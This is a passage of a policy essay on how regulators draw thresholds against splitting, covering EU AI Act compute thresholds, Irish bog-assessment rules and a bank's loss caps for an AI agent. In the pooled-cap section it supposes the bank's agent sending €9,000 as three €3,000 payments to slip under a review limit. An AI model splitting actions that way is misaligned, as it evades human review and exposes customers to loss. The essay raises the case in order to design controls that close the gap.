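Excluding parent models leaves a gap. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, then use that model to train a small one with only 5 × 10²⁴. The small model's total would include the operations used to generate any private training data with the large model, but not those used to train the large model itself. The small model could therefore stay below the threshold while having much of the large one's ability. But if the parent's training counted in full, a company that trained twenty tiny models from one large one would have twenty models above the threshold.

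Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a good-faith estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ can describe a model that used 1.04 × 10²⁵. This margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but a stricter one would make sense once the developer has the actual figures.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the rule is therefore stricter when the original figure is missing. This is useful because it gives the company a reason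 to ask for the figure.

The test has the same weakness as Ireland's rule on forests. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, the model ends up with 90% more training, but no company has added more than a third. The guidelines do not address such chains, although the Commission calls the test only "indicative" and could still treat one of the companies as the provider. A better test would count all modifications since a company last accepted a provider's duties. Each company would then have to pass its compute figures on to the next.

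When it wrote the guidelines, the European Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. The test therefore places no burden on most companies at present, but it has also been tried little in practice.

### A fixed line in a growing industry

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers for breaking these rules, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

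The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and training runs have grown since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The category is growing even though its definition hasn't changed, and the newest models in it are less likely to be among the most advanced, which the law was meant to cover.

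The European Commission has a duty to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, as its *General FAQ* page confirms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but lists work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new threshold by early December. Postponing the criteria seems a mistake, because a new threshold will also go out of date, and better criteria would make its exact value matter less.

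### A pooled cap beside the others

Once the rule-writer has decided what to add up, a pooled cap is the simplest protection against splitting. If the bank from the earlier example limits its AI agent's total expected loss to €12,000 a year, the agent, with an expected loss of €13,500, fails under all 15 possible taxonomies.

The bank can't tell from the cap which errors to fix, however. If it prevented every error in record reads and e-mail drafts, the total would fall to exactly €12,000 and the agent would pass. Errors in transfers would still cost €9,000 a year, and a single one could still cost a customer that much. An agent can therefore meet a pooled cap through improvements elsewhere, even if a small, severe category hasn't improved.

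If refunds and transfers are separate categories, keeping the €10,000 cap on each category as well would not help here, because transfers are already below it. The bank needs a limit on individual payments, such as human review of every payment above €5,000, whatever its category. The agent might then send €9,000 as three payments of €3,000, so the limit should apply to the total paid to the same recipient over, say, a month. This will also catch some customers who are paying a builder in instalments.

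Pooled caps have two other drawbacks. First, they require a common unit. A bank can count euros, but a hospital that wants to add missed diagnoses to privacy breaches has to decide how many of one equal the other. Second, those weights can shift when somebody changes the list of categories.

A pooled cap also penalises growth. If the bank doubles its number of customers, the expected loss doubles to €27,000, although no customer is at greater risk. The bank could let the cap rise with the number of customers. It should not tie the cap to the number of actions, because it could then raise the cap by having the agent read more records.

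Finally, the cap works only if it applies to the right unit. A bank that ran refunds on one agent and transfers on another could claim a €12,000 cap for each, so a single cap should cover everything that moves customers' money.

### Overrides and a default tier

Even a carefully drawn taxonomy will put some cases in the wrong category. An override lets an authority move such a case without rewriting the taxonomy. In Ireland, for example, the threshold for assessing quarries that extracted stone, gravel, sand or clay was 5 hectares, but a local authority could require an assessment below that if it expected significant effects.

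No such power existed for peat extraction. The Irish authorities had already marked Clonfinane Bog for its scientific value when extraction began there in 1994, on an area below the 50-hectare threshold. No one asked about an assessment until 1996, when the works covered more than 50 hectares. An override would have allowed the authority to ask for one before extraction started.

The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over models. It can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which could close the parent-model gap in a serious case. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

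Overrides that remove duties need more safeguards than overrides that add duties, because companies will lobby for exemptions. The 1985 directive let governments exempt a project in exceptional cases, but they had to consider another form of assessment, publish their reasons and inform the Commission before approving the project. Irish law let a minister grant exemptions without taking all of these steps, and the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland on this point too.

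The rule-writer must also decide how to treat a case that fits no category. Annex III of the AI Act is a closed list. The European Commission must review it every year and can change the conditions for exemption, but a new use can spread in the meantime.

Models above 10²⁵ operations fall in the strict tier by default. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't base its argument on safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with well-controlled risks still has risks to control. If the Commission grants the exception, the provider must report any substantial change in the facts, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

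A strict default is reasonable for a few very large models. Applying it to every unlisted use of AI would put spelling checkers and video games in the high-risk class until somebody reviewed them. A provisional tier would be less burdensome. A company with an unlisted use that affects people's jobs, income, health or liberty would have to notify the authority and keep records. The authority would then have a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to assign the use to a permanent tier.

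### Changing the categories later

A rule can require companies to set their categories before they test a model. Model providers in the EU are supposed to estimate their training compute before a large training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold. A company could similarly file its list of dangers and thresholds before it trains a model, and apply that list whatever the tests show.

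Errors last longer when the list is fixed in advance, and can last much longer when changing it requires legislation. The AI Act was published in July 2024 with a definition of "safety component" that many people found too broad or unclear. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendment of July 2026 narrowed the definition, so functions that only assist users or improve performance no longer count automatically. Companies had two years of uncertainty, although the correction came well before the duties for such products were due to apply.

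One compromise is to apply stricter thresholds and add new dangers to the list immediately, but to loosen thresholds only from the next model. This lets a laboratory respond to a new threat while preventing it from loosening a threshold that its current model is about to cross. Removals must also be allowed from the next model, or the list would fill up with obsolete dangers.

After changing its categories, the company should report results under both the old and new ones for at least one cycle. US health statisticians did this when they adopted a new international list of causes of death. They classified the same deaths from 1996 under both lists and found that the new one assigned about 30% fewer to influenza and pneumonia and about 55% more to Alzheimer's disease. Without this comparison, readers might have mistaken the effects of the new rules for real changes in how many people died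 of these diseases.

Double reporting takes little work if the company keeps a record of each test item, because it can regroup the items without running the tests again. It takes much more work if the new categories need new scoring instructions, since people or models then have to rate everything twice.

The rule also has to specify which result counts if the old and new categories produce different ones. Using the stricter result removes the incentive to revise categories just to get a more lenient one, but it also delays the correction of a category that was too strict. Using the stricter result for only one assessment cycle, and letting an outside reviewer shorten that period, would limit the delay.

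### Who decides what belongs together

All these rules leave room for judgment, so it matters who makes the final decision. The Commission decides for models with systemic risk. Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider can see a draft of the decision, respond to it and inspect its own file. The Commission also has to give reasons. Under Annex III, providers classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise them.

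The Commission can probably examine tens of models properly. Authorities could not examine every interview scheduler in Europe that carefully without long delays, and a small vendor may be unable to wait. Authorities could decide in advance only on exemptions that would remove the heaviest duties, and audit a random sample of the rest.

Letting an outside official decide whether four modules are one system shifts discretion from the vendor to the official, who may be overcautious, inconsistent or under political pressure. In 2025, France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They may have been right that the threshold was too low, but they also had an interest in raising it.

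Officials should therefore publish their grouping decisions with reasons, so that later vendors can predict the result and appeal if they get a different one. It would also help if the people who set a threshold were not the ones who apply it to a particular company. Both steps make favouritism easier to see, though they don't make the judgment objective.

### When a finer taxonomy is better

Rules against splitting tend to catch harmless cases. Ireland warned that an assessment for a very small area of bog would cost more than the peat was worth and would end farmers' traditional right to cut turf for their own use. Broad bans on families of drugs also tend to catch harmless compounds.

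In the ruling that condemned the splitting of projects, the European Court of Justice suggested several thresholds that vary with a project's nature and location, rather than demanding an assessment for every small plot. Such thresholds require finer categories of land. Planting trees on an active blanket bog destroys the bog, so even a few hectares can do permanent damage, while the same planting on ordinary farmland may do little.

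The two demands are compatible because a category can be split without splitting the total. A finer taxonomy is better if its categories differ in potential harm or in which safeguards work, people can reliably tell them apart, and there is enough evidence to judge each one separately.

The bank's split between refunds and transfers meets the first condition, since transfers lose far more on average. To meet the second, the bank could have its software block any refund larger than the original purchase, so the agent cannot log a large transfer as a refund. Meeting the third would require many more tests of transfers than the bank would otherwise run.

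A regulator who suspects the bank's motives can offer to approve the split if the pooled cap stays the same. A bank that wants its staff to spend their time reviewing transfers loses nothing by accepting. If the bank wanted the split to get a second €10,000 allowance, it no longer has a reason to split.
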